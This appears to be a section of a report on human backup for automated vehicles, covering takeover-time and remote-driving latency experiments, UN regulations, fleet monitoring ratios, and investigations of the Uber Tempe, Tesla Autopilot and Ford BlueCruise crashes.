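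Eye tracking showed part of the reason. Drivers looked more steadily at the centre of the road when the handover came at a predictable time than when it came because they had been looking away. In the second case, their gaze kept wandering for some time after they had control. After about ten seconds, the drivers who had expected the handover were also steering more steadily than the others. Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in early to get a feel for the process, had the same advantage on a longer timescale.

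A car that drifts a little within its lane is not necessarily in danger, so 40 seconds is not a minimum safe warning time. However, a driver who has to swerve or merge in the first few seconds will do so before their steering has recovered.

In a simulator experiment with different warning times, Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers with less warning reacted sooner but handled the situation worse. They also performed worse than people who had driven manually throughout. Other experiments have found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental load can respond quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. If researchers measured only takeover time, they would count these responses as good results.

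### When no request comes

Silent failures, in which the automation fails without issuing a takeover request, are the hardest case because the driver has to detect the problem as well as respond to it. Comparisons within experiments show that a request shortens takeover time by about 0.58 seconds. In the pooled data, however, takeover time averaged 2.40 seconds in conditions without a request and 2.75 seconds in conditions with one. This is probably because the studies without requests mostly involved level 2 automation, where participants were supposed to be watching the road and were less likely to have another task.

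Drivers supervising an automated car can fail to avoid a crash even when they are watching the road. Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars studied this on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Drivers supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes, until the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

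Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. Endsley and Kiris had described this kind of passive watching in 1995. The estimate is rough because the study had only 76 drivers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 39%. Drivers on a closed track may also trust the researchers to keep them safe, which could make them slower to intervene than on a public road. But these drivers had only half an hour to build up trust in the car, while owners of such cars have months.

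The result shows a limit of driver monitoring. A camera can detect whether a driver's eyes are open and pointing at the road, and a sensor can detect whether a hand is on the wheel. These devices should help with drivers who are asleep or looking at a phone, but they would not have identified the 21 drivers who crashed, because by those measures they were paying attention.

### The time that regulations allow

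The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour but now allows up to 130. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre. This normally may not begin until at least ten seconds after the demand, but it can start sooner if there is a severe failure. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

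Ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time, and an earlier review of 17 studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found it adequate. Another review found that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. Yet some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study took longer than ten seconds, and those in the study by Merat and colleagues needed several times as long to steer steadily.

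The regulation partly allows for this, because it doesn't rely on every driver responding in time. It requires the software to keep driving throughout the ten seconds and to make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. If the driver sleeps through the demand, the car slows to a stop, possibly in its own lane, which is unpleasant but much safer than the system failing without warning at speed. A driver who responds after three seconds and steers badly may be a greater risk than one who doesn't respond.

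The regulation also requires the car, as soon as the demand begins, to switch off any built-in screen that the driver is using for something other than driving. However, the experiments found the largest delays with handheld devices, which the car cannot take away from the driver.

A newer rule, UN Regulation No. 185, covers automated driving systems in general, including those that need no driver. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but it isn't in force yet. Under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect then unless more than a fifth of them do.

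The new framework uses the term "fallback user" for a person who must take back control when asked. The system must check that this person is ready before handing over, and bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition" if nobody responds, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that the text also refers to whether a person is looking at the area relevant to driving. Checking readiness before the handover addresses a weakness of a fixed time limit, since one driver may be ready in two seconds and another may need twenty. But a check of gaze alone would have passed the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track.

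The new rules also rely less on pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in service, according to UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. A manufacturer whose car needs a fallback user would presumably have to argue that people can perform that role, and takeover experiments are the obvious evidence. The FIA, the international motoring federation, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that it wants the fallback user's role to be clear and consistent between countries.

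Level 2 systems give drivers no comparable grace period, because *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) makes the driver responsible the whole time. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed changes that let these systems overtake without the driver's confirmation and let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The European Transport Safety Council objected in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). In its *Briefing*, the council argues that hands-off driving makes people overconfident, less attentive and slower to react, and that people can look ahead "while their thoughts are elsewhere".

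The test-track crashes support the council's last point, but they also suggest that keeping hands on the wheel is a weak remedy, because those drivers had their hands on the wheel and some still crashed. A hands-on rule might still save time for a driver who has understood the danger, since moving the arms accounts for much of the delay.

### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so participants may feel less need to hurry and may respond more slowly than they would on a road. Other features of the experiments tend to make participants faster. They are usually awake and sober, they know someone is watching them, and many expect something to go wrong.

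Habituation is harder to reproduce in an experiment. A session gives a driver little time to become complacent, whereas a commuter may use the same system twice a day for a year without a failure. The experiments provide only indirect evidence of the effect. Drivers react faster when they can anticipate a request to take over, and faster still when they have had one before, so a long period without requests should make them slower, but the pooled analysis does not measure by how much.

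Measuring rare failures requires far larger samples. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 drivers would fail to take over, researchers would need to test about 3,000 drivers, each facing a first surprise, and see no failures. This uses the same calculation that gave 300 test scenes for remote agents. The 129 studies had only about one and a half times that many participants in total, and most of the studies tested people more than once. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from drivers beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as someone asleep at the wheel, and that their averages cannot establish what time budget is safe. Testing for failures that rare would require about 300,000 drivers.

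## Experiments on remote operators and on supervising several machines

Unlike a distracted driver in the car, who can look up and see the whole road, a remote operator relies on delayed camera images and usually can't feel the car brake or swerve. Researchers have tested how well people drive a single car under these conditions and how many vehicles one person can supervise.

### What a remote operator sees and lacks

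Vay, which runs a car-sharing service with remotely driven cars in Las Vegas, seats its remote drivers at three screens with a steering wheel and pedals. Headphones carry street noise from microphones outside the car. According to *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), the screens also show the car's speed, the current latency and lines marking its planned path. The display marks an extra metre on either side of the path to allow for hazards such as the opening door of a parked car.

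The biggest loss for remote drivers is the sense of motion. A driver in the car feels hard braking, while Vay's remote drivers see it as a graphic on the screen. Camera images also make size and distance harder to judge.

Sending remote operators more information can worsen their performance. In one of the experiments in Mutzenich's *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022), people watched driving videos and answered questions about the scene. They did worse when the display included a rear-view feed, perhaps because it drew their attention from the road ahead. In another experiment in the same work, people watched 360-degree videos and had to choose a response quickly. They were faster and more accurate with a headset than with an ordinary screen.

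### The round trip from wheel to screen

When a remote driver turns the wheel, electronics convert its position into data, which a mobile network carries to the car. Software in the car converts the data into a command, and a motor moves the car's own steering wheel. Engineers call the time this takes motion-to-motion latency. The driver sees the result only after a camera captures the scene, a computer processes the video, the network carries it back, and the driver's computer decodes and displays it. This second delay is glass-to-glass latency, and the sum of the two is end-to-end latency.

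Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both the command delay and the video delay on a research car in Luxembourg. They put motion sensors on the operator's and the car's steering wheels, and a small light in front of the car's camera that came on when the car's steering wheel moved. The total delay averaged about 500 milliseconds over commercial 4G and 5G networks. The command side accounted for up to 60% of it, which most earlier studies would have missed because they measured only the video side. The car was parked and the operator was in a nearby building, so the delay could be longer for a moving car in another city.

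A faster network can't remove the delay in the steering hardware. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports that the steering took up to 750 milliseconds to follow a command, and describes the system as safe only below 20 kilometres per hour. At that speed, the car travels 4.2 metres in that time.

During a delay of 300 milliseconds, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and 4 metres at 30. During the 500 milliseconds that Provost and colleagues measured, a car at 30 miles per hour travels 6.7 metres. It travels an additional distance while the operator reacts.

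Delay also makes steering unstable. An operator who sees the car drifting turns the wheel, sees no effect for half a second, turns it further and then has to correct the overshoot. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) simulated an automatic lane-keeping program, which also became unstable once the video delay reached somewhere between 150 and 225 milliseconds. Since no human was driving, slow reflexes can't be the whole explanation for the instability.

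### How much delay people can handle

In February 2026, US Senator Markey's office wrote to seven driverless-vehicle companies that latency "as small as 300 milliseconds can reduce driving performance". The same figure appears in the summary of a much-cited 2019 experiment, which Neumeier's *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios* (2023) reprints.

In that experiment, 28 people drove a simulated car along a winding road, through a slalom of pylons and into a parking space. The simulator delayed their commands and the returning picture by 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds each. Its equipment added another 67 milliseconds, so the total delays were 67, 367 and 667 milliseconds.

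The longest delay made driving worse. On the slalom, the median speed fell from 20 to 15 kilometres per hour, and the median share of time spent partly outside the lane rose from zero to 3%. None of the delays made parking worse, probably because the car was moving at only about 4 kilometres per hour.

The middle delay is harder to judge. Neumeier and the other researchers thought driving on the winding road was about as good as with no added delay. But on the slalom, people drove significantly slower and turned the wheel further. They also wandered 19% more within the lane, by the median. This increase was not statistically significant under the strict threshold the researchers set because they were testing many measures, but with only 28 people, that is weak evidence that the delay was harmless. The researchers advised keeping the round-trip delay below 300 milliseconds and using trained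 operators.

The volunteers' median rating of their confidence in driving a car remotely with passengers on board fell from 2 beforehand to 0.5 afterwards.

*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises this experiment as finding no significant harm at a delay of 150 milliseconds and clear harm at 300. Those are the delays in each direction, so the round trips took 300 and 600 milliseconds. The paper also uses "glass-to-glass" for a delay measured from the steering input to the picture, which Provost and colleagues would call end-to-end. A company's latency figure therefore means little unless the company explains which parts of the loop the figure covers.

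In their own simulator study, Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive past roadworks, pedestrians and a faulty railway crossing, with total delays of 413 to about 700 milliseconds and varying video quality. People made more steering corrections when the delay was longer. They crashed 2.3 times as often with 300 milliseconds of added delay as with 100, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 7.6, so the longer delay could have modestly reduced crashes or greatly increased them. The researchers also report that delay and poor video raised heart rates, but their table pairs faster heart rates with longer gaps between beats, which is backwards, so that finding deserves little weight.

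Some people handle moderate delays well, often without noticing them. In *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025), 114 people drove in simulators with total delays of between 74 and 289 milliseconds and met hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. Of the 88 who had not been told about the delays, only three mentioned any difference in delay, and two of those three competed in online racing. Others blamed tiredness, stiff brakes or sensitive steering. Jernberg and Andersson judged 289 milliseconds manageable after a short learning period.

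They also had 18 people drive a real car on a test track from a laboratory 36 kilometres away. Most noticed a change at a delay of 495 milliseconds, though one noticed nothing at any delay. Operators evidently can't reliably detect a deteriorating connection by feel, so the system has to measure the delay and either display it, as Vay's does, or slow the car down.

| Study | People and setting | Total delay | Main result |
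|---|---|---|---|
| Neumeier | 28, simulator | 67, 367 and 667 ms | Some harm on the slalom at 367 ms, clear harm at 667 ms, none when parking |
| Jernberg and Andersson | 114, simulators | 74 to 289 ms | Manageable after a short learning period |
| Jernberg and Andersson | 18, real car on a track | 155, 295 and 495 ms | Most noticed a change at 495 ms |
| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | 25, simulator | 413 to about 700 ms | More steering corrections, effect on crashes unclear |

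Results for small robots are similar. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

Jernberg and Andersson found no agreed limit for video delay in earlier reviews. Some studies put the start of harm at 170 milliseconds, while others accept 500 for simple tasks at low speed. Much of this disagreement probably arises because the studies used different tasks. A driver creeping into a parking space can wait for the picture to catch up, which isn't possible when weaving between pylons. A single legal limit for every speed and manoeuvre would therefore be too strict for a car park or too loose for a main road.

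### Remote driving on real streets

Simulators leave out the variety of real traffic, which makes Vay's training records useful. Hans, who works for Vay, and Adamy analysed 14,292 kilometres driven by 25 trainees in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. A safety driver sat in the car throughout and stepped in 183 times, or once every 78 kilometres, because the remote driver had made a mistake or failed to react.

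Interventions were most frequent among trainees with less than 200 kilometres of remote driving experience, and became rarer with practice. Trainees braked late for traffic signs, for example, or responded impatiently to other road users. The impatience seems like ordinary bad driving, but connection delay could partly explain the late braking. Nobody measured how often the same people made these mistakes when driving from inside a car, so the effects of distance can't be separated from those of inexperience.

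The figure of 78 kilometres isn't a crash rate, because a careful safety driver intervenes well before a crash is certain. It also leaves out technical failures and other drivers' mistakes. And the conditions were favourable, with daylight, dry weather and streets limited to 35 miles per hour.

### Joining a scene halfway through

A remote operator who takes over a car first has to work out what is happening. Research on people in the driver's seat gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite a figure of about seven seconds for drivers to regain awareness of the traffic after looking away. Remote operators may well need longer, since they have not seen the road the car was on before they connected.

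In interviews for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts described the steps in remote driving. The operator receives a notification, connects and assesses the scene. If the car has reached a safe state, the operator takes over, drives it past the obstacle, brings it to a safe state again and hands control back. One expert stressed that the car must signal to the operator when it can drive itself again. Otherwise the operator has to guess when the job is finished.

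A remote assistant has to make the same assessment but doesn't have to steer the car with a half-second delay. If an operator takes 20 seconds to decide whether a car may cross a line, another half-second makes little difference. The latency experiments are therefore a poor guide to remote assistance, where misunderstanding the situation matters much more. The operator's answer can still go out of date, since a pedestrian may step in front of the car while the operator is thinking, so the software has to check the path again before acting on the answer.

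In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024) used a miniature vehicle to test an intermediate design, in which the operator sets the path and the speed separately. The aim was to make remote driving simpler.

### Watching several vehicles at once

Published estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), a study from Coventry University. The estimates vary partly because most experiments had operators both watch the vehicles and fix their problems, so the result depended on how long each problem took to fix, as the fan-out formula predicts.

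In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, the Coventry researchers Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested only the monitoring task. Each of the 24 participants watched three, five, seven and nine simulated cars on a large screen, for 15 minutes at a time. The cars regularly stopped for about 20 seconds, for example at traffic lights. About once every ten minutes, each car also made a longer, more ambiguous stop, such as staying put after the light had turned green. Participants had to decide which cars were stuck and assign them to an imaginary colleague.

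People were most aware of the situation when supervising five cars, and they monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage, calling for help the cars did not need. Giving each operator fewer cars is therefore not automatically safer, though needless calls waste time more than they endanger anyone.

The results for nine cars are less clear. The study's summary describes nine as a manageable temporary surge, without significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) describes a considerable drop. Both could be true if performance fell but 24 people were too few to make the fall statistically significant. Either way, this experiment isn't enough evidence for a company to plan for nine.

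Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. If the car has already stopped, this delay mostly prolongs the hold-up, but a car moving at 30 miles per hour towards something it hasn't detected travels about 174 metres in that time. In this arrangement, the colleague who takes the call still has to understand the scene from scratch.

### Whether alerts and messages help

The Coventry display gave each car's reason for stopping, timed how long it had stood still and turned the border of its video amber after ten seconds. For some stops, the researchers left the border unchanged. People then intervened more, whether or not the car needed help, although the researchers had expected them to miss more problems. Bogg and Birrell think that the amber border reassured people that the car was aware of its situation. If so, the alert prevented some useful interventions as well as unnecessary ones.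 However, the stop without an alert was always the car's last in the trial, so its timing may have influenced the result.

The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (correlation 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. Participants couldn't see inside the car, and some suggested adding an interior camera or a progress message.

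The text messages had the strongest influence. Participants helped 92% of the time when a car sent a request for help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Following the messages this closely is efficient if they are right, but such a monitor adds little protection when the car's self-assessment is wrong, and catching those errors is the main reason to have a monitor.

Alerts can also be delivered by touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), participants wore a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was. The ground scenario had eight vehicles around the participant's own, while the aerial one had 14 drones at three heights. People who monitor drones have to track hazards above and below as well as on every side, so the number of cars one person can monitor may not apply to drones.

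### Laboratory limits and company ratios

Waymo has about 43 cars per agent, six to nine times the five to seven that suited participants in the Coventry study. Those participants watched every car constantly and fixed nothing, while remote assistants deal with a car when it sends a request, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is understaffed. At 43 cars per agent, most of the fleet must be unwatched at any moment, so safety depends on each car detecting its own problems.

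The workload differs too. The Coventry researchers scheduled an ambiguous stop for each car about every ten minutes to keep people engaged. At that rate, an operator who took one minute to resolve each stop could have handled at most ten cars, with no time left for watching. An agent giving one-minute answers could cover 43 cars only if each car needed help no more than once every 43 minutes.

Most laboratory estimates are for one person with a fixed set of machines, but companies can also pool their staff. NASA researchers call this arrangement m:N, in which *m* operators share *N* vehicles. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson (2023) study it for small drones in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, and point out that nobody yet knows how operators will divide the vehicles among themselves.

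Pooling agents shortens waits even when the ratio of cars to agents stays the same. Suppose again that each car asks for 20 seconds of help after every 30 minutes of driving, with random variation in both. An agent with 43 cars of their own would keep each car waiting about 16 seconds on average, because requests sometimes overlap. Seventy agents who share 3,000 cars would answer almost immediately, unless a single event made hundreds of cars ask at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, tests a small version of this problem by having one operator handle parallel requests from several vehicles. It also cites the unanswered question of how many extra operators a group of vehicles needs once one of them requires a takeover.

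The participants also differ from a company's staff. The hazard-monitoring study with the vest recruited 18 postgraduates and research staff aged 24 to 35, and the volunteers in the main latency studies averaged about 27. Few had any training as remote operators, which probably makes the results too pessimistic. But the Coventry trials lasted only 15 minutes each, while vigilance on a quiet display tends to fail after 30 minutes and a night shift lasts for hours.

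## Crash investigations with a backup person on board

Crash investigators can often reconstruct an accident to a fraction of a second. The car's data recorder stores its speed, steering and braking, and the software's logs list what it detected. A cabin camera may show where the driver was looking, and phone records may show whether a phone distracted them. Investigators can then estimate whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. Unlike volunteers in takeover-time experiments, these drivers did not know anyone would study them.

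This evidence is skewed toward failures of human backup, because a driver who brakes in time leaves no crash to investigate. If drivers caught 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the crash files would contain only the hundredth. Investigations can therefore help explain how human backup fails, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and it carried a safety driver whose job was to take over when the software made a mistake. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

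| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classification changes to an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to a bicycle | Looking down |
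| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path; one-second suppression of braking begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alert sounds and a gentle slowdown begins | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

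Uber's software could not anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects as she walked steadily across the road, and until the last moments it predicted that none of them would enter the car's path.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When a hazard called for very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, and it gave the driver no alert during that second. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the software only sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber relied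 on the driver to respond in an emergency, but the driver got only 0.2 seconds of warning.

Whenever its experimental software was driving, Uber also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which did not depend on that software. It did so partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

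The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Yet when an alert signaled that the software was disengaging, about 19 minutes before the crash, she took control within three seconds, close to the average in the simulator experiments. She received no alert for the hazard she later missed.

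An attentive driver with average reactions might just have stopped in time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the pedestrian, at 20 metres per second. Full braking would have stopped it in about 22 metres, so the driver had roughly 2.6 seconds to start braking. (The NTSB's own figure is 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracted the time needed to stop rather than the distance.) In the pooled experiments, drivers who received no takeover request took 2.4 seconds on average to respond. A driver who started braking half a second too late would have reached the pedestrian's position at about 30 miles per hour, though she might have walked clear by then.

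According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. The board also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely because it rarely fails. The driver had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely watched the cabin videos that could have revealed her phone use.

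Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The outcome partly fits Green's warning that the human overseer gets the blame, although watching television on duty is harder to excuse than misjudging a case under time pressure.

When Uber resumed testing after the crash, in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's gaze in real time and left Volvo's automatic braking on. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving division.

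### What the Autopilot crashes had in common

Owners of level 2 cars far outnumber safety drivers and lack the training and supervision that safety drivers get as employees. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, and closed the investigation in April 2024. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) classifies 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use.

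| What NHTSA found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Crash involved the test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
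| Evidence was inconclusive | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA set aside 377 of the 956 crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot played no clear part, or the evidence was inconclusive. The total is therefore a poor measure of the harm Autopilot caused. The 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people and injured 49, are the most relevant to human backup.

In 109 of those frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long an engaged driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42 and less than two seconds in 8. NHTSA could also determine how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all.

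In more than half of the 109 crashes, drivers had at least twice the average takeover time from the experiments, so slow reflexes can't explain this pattern. Fortune (2022) reported at an earlier stage of the investigation that many drivers were holding the wheel as Tesla required and still did nothing. Where video existed, parked emergency vehicles should have been visible for an average of eight seconds. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, which is too late for a handover.

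These visibility estimates probably overstate slightly how early an attentive driver would recognise the danger. At 65 miles per hour, a fire engine is 230 metres away eight seconds before impact, and a driver may see it well before realising that it isn't moving. The crash data also don't always show whether a driver was looking elsewhere or, like some on Volvo's test track, saw the obstacle but did not act.

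NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. It called Tesla an outlier because Autopilot had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged but let them use it in a wide range of conditions. In its closing summary, NHTSA said a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do led to foreseeable misuse.

Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in just 18% of the crashes that US police record. The investigation therefore didn't produce a crash rate, and its data can't show whether drivers crash more or less often with Autopilot than without it.

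### Later investigations

Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot in December 2023 and changed the software to strengthen the checks on drivers. When NHTSA closed its investigation four months later, it opened a recall query into whether the fix was adequate, because cars that had it were still crashing. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

Attention has since moved to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that is also level 2, despite its name. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. This is the opposite of Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. A driver can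 notice glare without an alert, but may not know that it has also impaired the cameras. Tesla estimated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA upgraded that inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and a recall typically follows this step. A separate investigation, opened in 2025, concerns 58 incidents in which Teslas using the system reportedly broke traffic laws. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports 46 special crash investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance technology over the past decade, more than a dozen of them into crashes that killed at least one person.

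Reports of deaths have continued. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, describes a New Jersey crash that killed an 82-year-old. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further cases in partly redacted federal records. Knowing that the system was on doesn't establish what the driver saw or did, or whether the software was at fault.

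The most complete recent findings are in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which examines two night-time crashes in early 2024. Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

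In both cases, a vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved out of the way moments earlier, almost the same scene that Volvo's researchers had staged on their test track. The swerves are evidence that a driver could avoid the stopped vehicles, though one of the drivers who swerved then lost control and hit a barrier.

BlueCruise gave the drivers less protection than they may have assumed. Above 65 miles per hour, its cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to prevent sudden braking for bridges and signs. The same concern about false alarms had shaped Uber's software. The owner's manual did not mention the limit. The cars also had automatic emergency braking, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to react reliably in these conditions.

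A camera monitored the drivers' eyes, but it gave its first alert only after the driver had looked away for five seconds straight, and even a brief glance at the road restarted the count. In five seconds, the car in the San Antonio crash would have covered 167 metres. The camera also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction, likely by the navigation screen. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was impaired by alcohol, travelling at 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone and probably using a phone. The board wants Ford's system to add up short glances away from the road over time, which might have detected the San Antonio driver's distraction but would do little about drunk driving.

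### When the override itself goes wrong

Some of these drivers accidentally overrode the automation. In the 111 such cases in NHTSA's Autopilot data, the driver apparently turned the wheel hard enough to switch off automatic steering while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 of these crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. The drivers probably thought the car was still steering. Autopilot's design made this mistake easier because it resisted small corrections and then switched its steering off. Competing systems paused their steering during a correction and resumed it afterwards.

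Letting a driver override the software immediately is the right rule when the software is wrong, but it is dangerous when the driver makes a mistake that the software might have avoided. In June 2026 a Tesla using Full Self-Driving ran off a residential street in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports preliminary findings that the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, overriding the software, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 miles per hour in a 30 mph zone. The NTSB has not yet determined why the driver did this.

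Switching off automation may also come too late to restore control, as on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. A faulty sensor caused conventional flight-control software, with no AI, to push the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX down repeatedly after take-off. According to Ethiopia's accident report, the crew used the cutout switches, which stopped the automatic trim but also disabled the pilots' electric trim controls. The pilots could then adjust the tail only with a hand-operated wheel, which was too hard to turn because of the air load at high speed. Electric trim later came back on, the software pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. American investigators gave more weight to the crew's handling, including engine thrust left too high. On either account, the pilots could not correct by hand the nose-down trim that remained after they switched off the automation.

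### The rescues in California's records

The best-known record of successful intervention comes from California, which made companies report how often their test cars disengaged. The state counted a disengagement when the driving software failed or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies reported thousands of disengagements, and the great majority did not end in a crash. Safety drivers evidently catch errors, so the Tempe crash can't be typical of their work.

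However, the counts measure neither the driver nor the software well. Suppose a company reports ten disengagements in 10,000 miles. Its software might have made ten dangerous errors, all of which the driver caught. It might have made 20, and the driver missed half but was lucky. Or it might have made two, and a nervous driver also took over eight times unnecessarily. A driver who watches television will also disengage less often than one who watches the road, which makes the software look better.

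A company can change its reported disengagement rate without changing its cars. Partway through 2018, Apple began counting only the disengagements it considered important, and its reported rate fell from roughly one per mile to one per 2,000 miles. The rate also depends on where a company tests. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in about 629,000 miles in 2020 and 292 in 2.3 million miles in 2021, so its rate nearly quadrupled as it expanded testing in San Francisco's difficult traffic. If investors or journalists rank companies by these rates, a company has a reason to tell its drivers to wait longer before stepping in.

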